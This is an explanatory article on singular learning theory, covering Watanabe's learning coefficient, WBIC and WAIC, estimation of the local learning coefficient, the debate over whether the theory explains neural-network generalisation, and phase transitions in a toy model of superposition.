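# Singular learning theory and its use in AI interpretability and alignment

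## What is singular learning theory?

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings compute the same function. Neural networks are the best-known models of this kind. Sumio Watanabe of the Tokyo Institute of Technology built most of the theory from 1999 onwards, using tools from algebraic geometry. Its central quantity is the real log canonical threshold, which machine-learning researchers usually call the learning coefficient and write as λ. In a singular model, λ replaces half the parameter count, which classical statistics uses to set the penalty for a model's complexity. Since 2023, Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and others at the research organisation Timaeus have used the theory to study how neural networks develop during training, with the aim of improving AI safety.

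### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions $p(x|w)$, one for each setting of the parameters $w = (w_1, \dots, w_d)$. In a neural network, the parameters are the connection weights. The loss $L(w)$ is the average of $-\log p(x|w)$ over the distribution that generates the data, so it is low when the model gives high probability to the data that occur. In practice, one has only $n$ samples and can compute only the empirical loss $L_n(w)$, which is the same average over those samples. If $w_0$ is a parameter that minimizes $L$, the difference $K(w) = L(w) - L(w_0)$ is zero at the best parameters and positive elsewhere. Most of the theory concerns the shape of $K$ near its zeros.

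A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over parameters $w$ rather than choosing a single one. It starts with a prior $\varphi(w)$, chosen before seeing any data. After seeing the data, it updates the prior to the posterior, which is proportional to $\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}$, and predicts by averaging $p(x|w)$ over the posterior.

The Fisher information matrix measures how fast the model's distribution changes as $w$ moves in each direction. Formally, it is the expected outer product of the gradient of $\log p$ with itself. If moving $w$ in some direction doesn't change any predictions, the matrix has a zero eigenvalue and therefore no inverse. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix is always positive definite, and singular otherwise. As a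 rule of thumb, he says that models with layers, hidden variables or grammatical rules are singular.

Two hidden units are enough to see why. Take a network with one input $x$ and output $v_1\tanh(w_1x) + v_2\tanh(w_2x)$. If both units have the same incoming weight $u$, the output is $(v_1+v_2)\tanh(ux)$, and only the sum of the outgoing weights matters. The pairs (1, 1), (3, −1) and (0, 2) all compute $2\tanh(ux)$, and no amount of data can separate them. Raising $v_1$ while lowering $v_2$ by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged, so the Fisher matrix has no inverse anywhere on the line $v_1 + v_2 = 2$. (Swapping two different hidden units also leaves the function alone, but that only produces a separate copy of the same solution. The trouble comes from continuous families.)

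Other researchers studied such points before Watanabe or at the same time. Kenji Fukumizu, in *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons*, derived the condition under which a layered network's information matrix becomes singular, because methods for choosing training examples relied on that matrix. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, then showed that splitting one hidden unit of a small network into two identical ones turns a stationary point into a line of stationary points, all with the same loss. Under a condition on the second derivatives, part of the line consists of local minima and the rest of saddles. When the network is trained on one example at a time, its parameters drift randomly along the line until they reach the saddles and escape. Fukumizu and Amari proposed this as a cause of plateaus, the long periods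 in which the loss hardly changes before it suddenly drops.

In a regular model, the best-fitting parameter has an approximately Gaussian distribution around the true one when $n$ is large. AIC and BIC, the standard criteria for choosing between models, rely on this. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, explain that the Gaussian approximation fails at singular points, so both criteria fail too. Hagiwara, Toda and Usui had already noticed in 1993 that AIC did badly at choosing the size of a network. Amari and colleagues credit Watanabe with first studying how singularities affect Bayesian inference.

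### The learning coefficient

Draw a parameter at random from the prior and ask how likely it is to be nearly optimal, with $K(w) < \varepsilon$ for some small tolerance $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, this probability, or volume, follows the law

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number $m \geq 1$ is its multiplicity. When λ is small, the near-optimal region shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so the parameters can vary a lot without making the fit much worse.

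With one parameter and $K = w^2$, the condition $K < \varepsilon$ means $|w| < \varepsilon^{1/2}$. The length of that interval is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so λ = 1/2. For the flatter loss $K = w^4$, the interval is $|w| < \varepsilon^{1/4}$, so λ = 1/4. A regular model with $d$ parameters has a bowl-shaped $K$, roughly a sum of $d$ squares. Its near-optimal region is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with radii proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$. The volume of that ellipsoid is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, so λ = d/2.

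The two-parameter function $K = (u+v)^2$ is a simplified version of the pair of identical hidden units. Its near-optimal region is a strip along the line $u + v = 0$ with a width proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so λ = 1/2. A regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1, but here K doesn't change along the line, so that direction adds nothing to λ.

The case $K = a^2b^2$ arises when a network with a single hidden unit, $v\tanh(wx)$, learns a target that is zero everywhere. The network fits this target exactly when $v = 0$ or $w = 0$, so the best parameters form a cross. In the positive quadrant of the square, $K < \varepsilon$ means $ab < \delta$ with $\delta = \varepsilon^{1/2}$, and this region has area $\delta + \delta\log(1/\delta)$. The leading term is $\varepsilon^{1/2}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ up to a constant, where the logarithm comes from the extra area near the crossing. So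 λ = 1/2 again, but $m = 2$.

With a uniform prior on parameters between −1 and 1, the difference is easy to see in numbers:

| K | Parameters | λ | m | Share of the domain with K < 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1% |
| $w^4$ | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 10% |
| $u^2+v^2$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.008% |
| $(u+v)^2$ | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1% |
| $a^2b^2$ | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% |

### Resolution of singularities

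For most models, nobody can compute the volume directly. Watanabe's central step was applying resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, which turns any analytic $K$ into a simple product of powers. (A function is analytic if it equals its Taylor series near each point.)

1. Pick a point where $K = 0$. Hironaka's theorem supplies new coordinates $u$ around it, usually in several overlapping patches, through a map $w = g(u)$.
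2. In each patch $K$ becomes a monomial, $K(g(u)) = u_1^{2k_1}u_2^{2k_2}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$, with whole-number exponents.
3. The change of coordinates stretches and squeezes volume. The factor by which it does so, multiplied by the prior, is also a monomial $|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|$ times a positive function.
4. Each coordinate with $k_j > 0$ yields the number $(h_j+1)/2k_j$. The smallest of these over all coordinates and patches is λ. The multiplicity $m$ is the largest number of coordinates in a single patch that attain it.

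The fraction in step 4 comes from integrating $u^h$ over the region where $u^{2k} < \varepsilon$, which gives a weighted volume proportional to $\varepsilon^{(h+1)/2k}$. With several coordinates, the piece that shrinks most slowly as $\varepsilon \to 0$ dominates, so the exponent is the minimum of these fractions. Ties for the minimum produce the logarithms.

The loss $a^2b^2$ is already a monomial, so it needs no change of coordinates. Both $h$ values are 0 and both $k$ values are 1, so each coordinate gives 1/2. Since the two coordinates tie, the rule gives λ = 1/2 with $m = 2$, matching the direct calculation. The regular loss $u^2+v^2$ needs the substitution $v = us$, which turns it into $u^2(1+s^2)$ and multiplies areas by $|u|$. With $h = 1$ and $k = 1$, the rule gives (1+1)/2 = 1, which is d/2.

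Watanabe works through a case where the answer is hard to guess, a small neural network with three parameters and $K = (ab+c)^2 + a^2b^4$. His resolution uses four patches. In one of them, $K$ becomes $a^2b^4(c^2+1)$ in the new coordinates, with volume factor $|ab^2|$. The coordinate $b$ gives (2+1)/4 = 3/4. No patch gives a smaller value, so λ is 3/4, half the regular value of 3/2. Different resolutions of the same $K$ always give the same λ and $m$.

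However, λ depends on the target. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) gives a small example, the network $b(ax)^r$, with weights $a$ and $b$ and activation function $z^r$, where $r \geq 2$. When the target is zero, λ is 1/(2r); for any other target the network can represent, it is 1/2. Graziani also showed that, for networks with polynomial activations, λ drops where the map from parameters to functions loses rank, but can keep its ordinary value at another kind of irregularity, where two branches of the set of computable functions merely cross. The prior can also affect λ. Watanabe notes that Jeffreys' prior, which vanishes at singularities, raises λ to at least d/2.

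### Free energy and generalisation error

The free energy $F_n$ of a model is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over its prior, gives to the data. Bayesian statisticians compare models by it, and lower is better. For large $n$,

$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + \text{a bounded random term}.$$

The volume law explains the shape of this formula. With $n$ samples, the data can rule out parameters whose $K$ is much above $1/n$. The remaining parameters have a prior volume of about $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of that volume. In a regular model, $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$, so the formula reduces to BIC.

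The Bayesian generalisation error is the loss of the averaged prediction on fresh data minus the lowest loss the model can reach. Its expected value is λ/n to leading order, where λ is the same quantity as above.

Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, tested this on an 18-parameter network with three inputs, three tanh hidden units and three outputs. A network with one hidden unit generated the data, so the model had two more hidden units than it needed. If the model were regular, λ would be 9, which at $n = 200$ would give an expected error of 0.045 and a free-energy penalty of 9 log 200, or about 48. Watanabe estimated λ at about 5.6, which gives an expected error of 0.028 and a penalty near 30. Over 100 data sets the measured error averaged 0.0264, with a standard deviation of 0.0120. The match with 0.028 is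 weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimate of 5.6 appears to come from the same runs (it equals $n/2$ times the sum of the measured generalisation and cross-validation errors). But the regular prediction of 0.045 is far outside the sampling error of the average, so counting parameters clearly overestimates the error here.

These theorems require that the parameters lie in a bounded region, that the log-likelihood be analytic in them, and that the variance of the log-likelihood ratio stay within a constant multiple of its mean near the optimum. The variance condition holds if the model contains the true distribution or is regular at the optimum. It can fail when a singular model does not contain the true distribution, as is normal for a neural network trained on real data.

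### WBIC and WAIC

The free energy formula cannot be applied directly to data because λ depends on the true distribution, which is unknown. Watanabe devised two criteria that need only the samples. The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) estimates the free energy, and the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) estimates the loss on new data.

WBIC uses a tempered posterior, proportional to $\varphi(w)\,e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}$, where β is the inverse temperature. At β = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and at β = 0 it is the prior. The free energy is exactly the area under the curve of the average of $nL_n(w)$ as β runs from 0 to 1. Measuring that area by sampling at many temperatures takes a lot of computation. But the curve falls steadily, so its height equals the area at exactly one β, and Watanabe proved that this β approaches $1/\log n$ as $n$ grows. WBIC therefore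 samples from the tempered posterior at β = 1/log n and averages $nL_n(w)$ over the samples. To leading order that average is $nL_n(w_0) + \lambda/\beta$, which at this temperature is $nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n$. It does not include the free energy's $\log\log n$ term, as the expansions in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) also show.

Because the average rises with 1/β at the rate λ, two temperatures are enough to estimate λ itself. One takes the difference between the two averages and divides it by the difference in 1/β. Watanabe tried both procedures on reduced-rank regression, a linear network with one hidden layer and no activation function. It had six inputs and six outputs, and the true map had rank 3. Across 100 data sets of 500 samples, WBIC picked three hidden units every time. The estimates of λ came close to the exact values:

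| Hidden units | Half the parameters | Exact λ | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.93 |
| 3 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.44 |
| 4 | 24 | 15 | 14.69 |
| 5 | 30 | 16 | 15.74 |
| 6 | 36 | 17 | 16.53 |

The estimates tend to fall below the exact values in the larger models, which Watanabe attributes to terms that grow more slowly than log n. Each hidden unit beyond the true rank adds 12 parameters but raises the exact λ by only 1 or 1.5.

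WAIC needs only the ordinary posterior at β = 1. For each training point $X_i$ one computes two things from the posterior samples: the logarithm of the average of $p(X_i|w)$, and the variance of $\log p(X_i|w)$. Then

$$\text{WAIC} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log \mathbb{E}_w[p(X_i|w)] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}_w[\log p(X_i|w)].$$

The first term is the training loss of the averaged prediction, and the second corrects for the tendency of training loss to underestimate the loss on new data. Watanabe proved that WAIC agrees for large $n$ with leave-one-out cross-validation, which refits the model $n$ times, each time leaving out one data point and testing the model on it. In the 18-parameter experiment, WAIC implied an average error of 0.0278 against the true 0.0264, and its correlation with cross-validation was 0.996. An older criterion, DIC, gave −35.1 on the same scale. DIC evaluates the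 model at the average parameter, which may be far from the best parameters when they form a curved set.

WAIC is right on average, but not necessarily for each data set. The generalisation error and the cross-validation error add up to nearly 2λ/n, a fixed number, so when one is low the other tends to be high. In the experiment the correlation between WAIC and the true error was −0.873. Both criteria also assume accurate posterior samples. Watanabe ran ten chains per data set for those 18 parameters and discarded the first 100,000 steps of each.

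### Where λ is known

Mathematicians have exact values for some families of models. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe solved reduced-rank regression in 2005, and Aoyagi later extended the result to linear networks of any depth. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, restates the formula. For a network without bias terms whose true map has rank $r$,

$$\lambda = \frac{r(H_{\text{in}}+H_{\text{out}}-r)}{2} + \frac{a(\ell-a)+S^2}{4\ell} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_j M_j^2.$$

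Here $H_{\text{in}}$ and $H_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs, and a layer's spare width is its width minus $r$. The $M_j$ are the spare widths of the $\ell+1$ narrowest layers, and $S$ is their sum. A layer is in this group if its spare width is at most $S/\ell$. The number $a$ is $S - (M-1)\ell$, where $M$ is $S/\ell$ rounded up. The first term is half the dimension of the set of rank-$r$ matrices, and the rest accounts for spare width. With six inputs, six hidden units, six outputs and rank 3, every spare width is 3. The first term is 13.5 and the rest adds 3.5, which gives the 17 in the table. If any layer has no spare width, the rest is zero.

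Exact values are also known for restricted Boltzmann machines, naive Bayes networks and some tree-shaped models with hidden variables. Aoyagi extends the analysis to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The kink at zero makes the function non-analytic, so Aoyagi divides the input space into regions where the network is linear.

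No general formula for λ is known for networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, even with a single hidden layer. Kurumadani (2026) derives an upper bound for a wide class of these functions in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*. The bound matches the known exact values when the network has one input, but it can exceed the true value when there are two or more. For Watanabe's 18-parameter tanh network the bound is 6, just above the estimate of 5.6. The six weights of the one necessary hidden unit contribute 3, and the twelve weights of the two spare units contribute at most another 3. For the much larger networks in use today, researchers estimate a local version of λ around the trained weights by sampling.

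## Does the theory explain why neural networks generalise?

A model generalises if it predicts well on data outside its training set. Neural networks often do so even with more parameters than training examples, which classical statistics gives no reason to expect. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, illustrates the puzzle with results by Zhang and colleagues. Large networks reach zero training error even when the correct labels are replaced with random ones, and a two-layer network needs only $2n + k$ parameters to fit any labelling of $n$ points in $k$ dimensions. So a network that recognises new photographs could have fitted its training photographs just as well with a function that fails on new ones.

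Wei, Murfet and colleagues argued in *Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good* (2022) that classical measures of complexity miss singularities. A Bayesian learner's expected error on new data is about λ/n, and λ can be far below d/2, so a model with many parameters doesn't necessarily have a large error. In *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), Lau, Furman and colleagues applied Aoyagi's formula to random linear networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and found that deeper networks tended to have a smaller λ, even though they had more parameters.

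The theory shows how a model with a huge number of parameters can generalise. It's much less clear that it explains why neural networks do so on real data. Testing that first requires a value of λ for a real network.

### Estimating λ around a trained network

Training ends at one parameter setting $w^*$, so the relevant quantity is the local learning coefficient (LLC). It is defined by the same volume law as λ, but counts only parameters in a small ball around $w^*$. Two settings that compute the same function can have different LLCs. Take a linear network with five inputs, hidden layers of three and two units, one output and a target of zero. It fits the target if any one of its three weight matrices is zero. Formulas in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) give an LLC of 1 if only the last matrix is zero, 1.5 if only the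 middle one is, and 2.5 if only the first one is, with the other matrices at full rank. In these cases the output is zero only if two, three or five numbers, respectively, are zero, and each number adds 1/2 to the LLC.

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by checking how much the loss rises when the parameters move around $w^*$ at random:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}.$$

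The average runs over a tempered posterior with an extra Gaussian pull towards $w^*$, proportional to $\exp(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2)$. To draw from it they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise:

1. Start at $w^*$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data. Move a little downhill, and a little back towards $w^*$.
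3. Add Gaussian noise to every parameter, and repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
4. Discard the early part of the chain. Average the loss over the rest, subtract the loss at $w^*$ and multiply by $n\beta$.

The volume law explains why this gives λ. Ignoring logarithms, the amount of parameter space with excess loss near ε is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}$, and the tempered posterior weights it by $e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}$. The average excess loss is therefore $\lambda/(n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives λ. With a million samples, $n\beta$ is about 72,000, so an average rise of 0.001 in the loss corresponds to an LLC of about 72.

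The inverse temperature β controls how far the chain moves into regions of higher loss, and is set to 1/log n, following Watanabe's WBIC. The strength γ controls how tightly the chain stays near $w^*$. If γ is too small, the chain can move to a region of lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. If it is too large, the pull towards $w^*$ outweighs the gradient and the samples no longer reflect the shape of the loss. Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10 when a chain has problems. In their experience the step size matters most. If it is too small, the chain doesn't reach equilibrium and the estimate is too low, while too large a step size causes numerical errors that inflate the estimate or make the chain diverge.

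Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the version of this estimator with the Gaussian pull converges to the true LLC. With small batches, there is also no formal guarantee that the samples come from the right distribution. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, checked the effect of small batches on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty units. For data sets of 100 to 100,000 points, SGLD agreed closely with a standard sampler that uses the whole data set at every step.

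The best test of the estimates' accuracy comes from deep linear networks, where Aoyagi's formula gives the exact global λ. Lau and colleagues randomly generated more than 500 such networks, with up to 100 million parameters. The estimates tracked the exact values across the whole range, both at the parameters that generated the data and at parameters found by gradient descent. However, the global λ is the smallest LLC among the best solutions, so the LLC at a randomly chosen solution could be larger, as in the five-input example. Lau and colleagues expected the difference to be small for these networks but didn't know that it was.

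The exact LLC of a nonlinear network is usually unavailable for comparison, so only the relative sizes of estimates mean much. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, varying one training setting at a time and repeating each run with five random seeds. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all went with higher test accuracy and a lower LLC, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. This fits the proposed explanation of generalisation, but it is a correlation in one architecture and one data set, and the training settings could lower the LLC and raise accuracy separately.

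### Description length

The LLC can also be understood outside Bayesian statistics, in terms of how long a message is needed to describe a network. Suppose a sender wants to transmit $n$ data points to a receiver who knows the model but not its parameters. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits a parameter setting and then the data, compressed using the probabilities that this setting gives. Rounding the parameters shortens the first part, but if it raises the loss by ε, it lengthens the second part by about $n\varepsilon$. The sender should therefore round until ε is about $1/n$. The length of the message needed to specify the region within that tolerance is minus the logarithm of the region's volume, which is the free energy's penalty of about λ log n.

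In a regular model the overhead is (d/2) log n, or about 10 bits per parameter for a million data points. If λ were a tenth of d, it would be 2 bits per parameter. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals and colleagues, 2025) proves that singular models have a two-part code whose overhead, for large $n$, depends on the LLC in this way. The proof concerns an ideal code. Engineers compress networks by cruder methods, such as storing each weight with fewer digits, so the link to practical compression needs experiments. The paper studies this link in the Pythia language models, up to 6.9 billion parameters.

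Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had already measured a network's complexity in 1997 by the number of bits needed to specify a region of low loss. Later measures of this "flatness" often relied on the curvature of the loss at the minimum. Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that one can change such measures at will. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the curvature but not the function. The LLC stays the same, because a smooth, invertible change of coordinates stretches small volumes by a bounded factor and leaves the exponent alone. (The estimator isn't automatically invariant. Furman and Lau had to rescale its steps to match.)

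### Is a low λ the right kind of simplicity?

Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, accepts Watanabe's theorems but denies that they explain generalisation in neural networks. A low λ means that a function is cheap for a particular model to represent. It doesn't follow that the function is simple in any ordinary sense, or likely to be true. Skalse illustrates this with a model that has 15 parameters and computes polynomials:

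$$f(x) = \theta_1x^4 + \theta_2\theta_3x^3 + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2 + \theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x + \theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}.$$

Skalse argues that, given the single data point (1, 1), the model will favour $x^4$ over the constant function 1, which is simpler and looks like the sensible guess. The argument is that more parameters can move freely around $x^4$, which gives it the lowest λ.

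The example doesn't quite work as stated. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients, each coefficient contributes 1/2, and λ is 5/2 for both functions. Only the multiplicity differs (11 for $x^4$ and 7 for the constant), which favours $x^4$ by a much smaller log log n term. But Skalse's point still holds, because Lau and colleagues built a cleaner example in response. Their one-parameter model, $w^8f_1(x) + (1-w^8)f_2(x)$, combines the identity function $f_1$ with a random lookup table $f_2$. The LLC is 1/2 at the identity function and 1/16 at the lookup table, so a Bayesian learner with this model is biased towards the lookup table.

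Daniel Murfet answered in the comments that λ describes how hard it is to refine an almost correct parameter within a given model, and was never meant to measure complexity independently of the model. He also separated two questions. The first is how models with too many parameters can generalise at all. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering this, subject to doubts about the large-data limit, gradient descent and Watanabe's variance condition. The second is why neural networks, out of all such models, generalise well on natural data. Murfet agreed that the theory does not answer this, and Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism.

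Murfet and Skalse still disagree about how much the theory helps with the unanswered part. Murfet sees real progress in turning a question about error into a question about why networks have a low λ on natural data. Skalse agrees that this step isn't trivial, but would rather study the map from parameters to functions directly. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that λ already depends on that map, so the theory doesn't ignore it. That is correct, but it doesn't show whether a neural network's map favours the right functions.

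Some examples suggest that the theory does explain generalisation. One commenter considered a ReLU network with a single input, whose output is a chain of straight segments. If two neighbouring segments line up, the point where they join can move along the line without changing any output. Simpler functions therefore leave more parameters free to vary. Similarly, if a network of width three generates the data, a network of width four has a spare unit and a lower λ than if it needed all four. Skalse thinks that low λ and simplicity probably do go together in neural networks, but argues that this extra assumption then provides the whole explanation.

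Skalse's own explanation is that the parameter–function map assigns most of the parameter volume to simple functions. Another commenter objected that this also fails to single out neural networks. By a standard argument from coding theory, any map with a short description must assign little volume to very complex functions, including the maps of polynomial models that generalise badly.

### Gradient descent and the posterior

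Watanabe's theorems describe a learner that averages over the whole posterior, whereas stochastic gradient descent stops at a single point. Skalse does not think this matters much, because earlier results suggest that training a network resembles drawing random initial weights until a set of them fits the data. Murfet, although a proponent of the theory, considers the gap larger than Skalse does. Another commenter noted that networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise the table instead of learning a rule, and took this as evidence that gradient descent differs from Bayesian sampling. Skalse answered that the memorising solution has some posterior weight, so a Bayesian sampler would also find it occasionally. Settling this would require comparing how often each process finds it.

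Levine treats the gap as a central open question, although he notes that Khan and Rue derived stochastic gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. To make a start on it, he poses a problem called "Opposing staircases" about deep linear networks, where both sides are open to exact calculation. Such a network learns its target in separate pieces, one for each singular value $s$ of the matrix that relates inputs to outputs. With two layers and suitable starting weights, the strength $a$ of each piece follows

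$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a),$$

where τ sets the time scale. Starting near zero, $a$ stays small for a while, then rises quickly to $s$. Larger singular values go first, so the loss falls like a staircase, with a plateau before each drop.

The conjecture is that complexity rises as the loss falls. Aoyagi's formula makes this plausible. For a linear network with six inputs, six hidden units and six outputs, λ is 13.5 for a target of rank 0, then 15, 16 and 17 for ranks 1, 2 and 3. But those values hold at minima, and each plateau lies near a saddle point, where some directions lower the loss. The volume of parameters with loss below the saddle's loss plus ε doesn't shrink to zero as ε does, so the LLC is undefined there. Levine suggests counting only parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's on either side, and asks for a proof or refutation of the claim that the resulting exponent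 rises at each step. A proof would cover only linear networks.

### More parameters than data

The formulas for free energy and error hold as the number of data points $n$ goes to infinity with the number of parameters fixed. Skalse finds this limit uninteresting because classical learning theory already guarantees that a wide class of models generalises given enough data, whereas the puzzle is why neural networks generalise with little data for their size. Murfet replied that it is an empirical question whether the limit is informative, and that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well on fairly small data sets in toy models. He left open whether it would work as well for large language models.

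Dmitry Vaintrob gives a fuller version of the objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. In the worst case, the number of samples needed before the formulas hold grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. The formulas also need the singularity to be exact. Suppose $K = w^4 + 10^{-6}w^2$. The $w^2$ term dominates near $w = 0$, so the λ in Watanabe's theorem is 1/2. But it dominates only when $K$ is below about $10^{-12}$, so a learner with far fewer than $10^{12}$ samples will behave as if λ were 1/4. Small imperfections like this are everywhere in real networks, and Vaintrob expects the true limit to look almost regular, at a data size that nobody will reach.

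One of Vaintrob's examples is the factorisation of a trained weight matrix into two smaller ones. The theory makes a clear prediction if some singular values are exactly zero and a gap separates them from the rest, but in practice singular values tend to fall off gradually as a power law. Vaintrob reports that treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy, though he leaves out most of the calculation. Another example is modular addition, where mean-field theory, a different approximation that comes from physics, matches experiments. The leading term in mean-field theory comes from many neurons drawn independently from one distribution, and its coefficient, unlike λ, need not be a rational number.

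The deep linear experiments are some evidence on the other side, since the estimates were accurate for networks with 100 million parameters and only a million samples. But the data came from networks of the same kind, and many of the targets had exactly reduced rank, so they met the condition that Vaintrob says real weight matrices don't meet.

Muta and Imaizumi avoid both the infinite-data limit and the Bayesian learner. They proved that for any parameter within a distance δ of a best solution $w_0$, however training found it, the gap between training loss and expected loss on new data is, with high probability, at most

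$$96\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda(w_0)\,L\,B}{n}} + C\delta^2 + \eta.$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible loss in that neighbourhood, $L$ and $C$ reflect how fast the loss changes there, and the margin η sets the probability. The number of parameters does not appear explicitly, but the bound is very loose. With $L = B = 1$, its first term exceeds the largest possible loss until $n$ passes about 18,000λ, and the δ term doesn't shrink with more data. The model must also contain the true function, and the loss must be analytic, which rules out ReLU networks.

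The bound also gives no reason to prefer λ over the rank of the Hessian, which is the number of directions in which the loss curves upwards at $w_0$. Muta and Imaizumi first derive the bound with this rank, then prove that the rank is at most 2λ and substitute 2λ for it. The version with the rank is therefore at least as tight.

Vaintrob still values measurements made with the LLC estimator. In his work with Nina Panickssery on modular addition, the estimates tracked the description length of what the network had learned, both in networks that generalised and in networks that memorised. He argues that such results rest on general links between statistical physics and learning, and would hold even if singularities did not explain them. Murfet told Skalse that he valued the theory mainly for understanding phase transitions and the structure that emerges during training, and less for explaining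 generalisation.

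## What has the theory shown about how structure forms during training?

In singular learning theory, a phase transition is a switch from one kind of solution to another. The free energy formula predicts when a Bayesian learner will switch as it sees more data. The formula does not directly describe gradient descent, so researchers have had to use experiments to test whether networks switch in a similar way during training.

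### Why a Bayesian learner switches solutions

Divide the parameter space into regions, each surrounding one solution. The posterior probability of a region α is proportional to $e^{-F_n(\alpha)}$, where the region's own free energy is

$$F_n(\alpha) \approx nL_\alpha + \lambda_\alpha \log n + c_\alpha.$$

Here $L_\alpha$ is the lowest loss in the region, $\lambda_\alpha$ is its LLC, and $c_\alpha$ contains smaller terms, such as the effect of the prior. The loss term grows in proportion to $n$, but the complexity term grows only with $\log n$. A simple solution that fits worse can therefore have the lower free energy when there is little data, but with enough data the better-fitting solution has the lower free energy.

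Suppose solution A has a loss 0.001 higher than solution B, but its λ is 50 lower. Ignoring the smaller terms, the two free energies are equal when $0.001n = 50\log n$, which gives $n \approx 671{,}000$. As $n$ passes that number, most of the posterior moves from around A to around B. The switch is abrupt. Near the crossing, each extra sample adds about 0.0009 to the logarithm of the odds in favour of B, so 10,000 more samples (an increase of 1.5%) take the odds from even to about 10,000 to 1. If A and B had the same loss, most of the posterior would stay around A for all large $n$ because A has the lower λ.

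A Bayesian transition of this kind happens as the data set grows, but in ordinary training the data set is fixed and only the number of steps grows. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) defines a dynamical transition as a move during training from near one critical point of the loss (a point where the gradient is zero) to near another, with no other critical point in between. Neither kind of transition implies the other. For example, gradient descent may have no easy path between two regions even when the posterior strongly favours one of them.

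An S-shaped loss curve is not enough to show a transition of either kind. For example, if gradient descent on the one-parameter loss $K = w^2/(1+w^2)$ starts at $w = 10$, the slope is so small that the loss stays near 1 for a long time. Closer to zero the slope becomes more than 300 times steeper, the loss drops, and the curve levels off. The only critical point is $w = 0$, so there was no earlier solution to leave, even though the curve looks like a phase transition. To establish a dynamical transition, one has to show that the parameters were near an identifiable solution during the plateau.

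### A test in the toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues introduced the toy model of superposition in 2022 to study how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Chen and colleagues analysed a version that compresses six inputs into two hidden numbers and is trained to reconstruct them, with output $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$. Only one input is nonzero in each example. The six columns of $W$ can be drawn as arrows in a plane, and Chen and colleagues proved that some arrangements in which the arrows form a regular polygon are critical points.

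In the pentagon, the network represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, with a loss of 0.0687 and a λ of 7. The hexagon represents all six, which lowers the loss to 0.0482 and raises λ to 8.5. Representing the sixth input constrains three more parameters (two for the arrow and one for the bias), and each adds 1/2 to λ.

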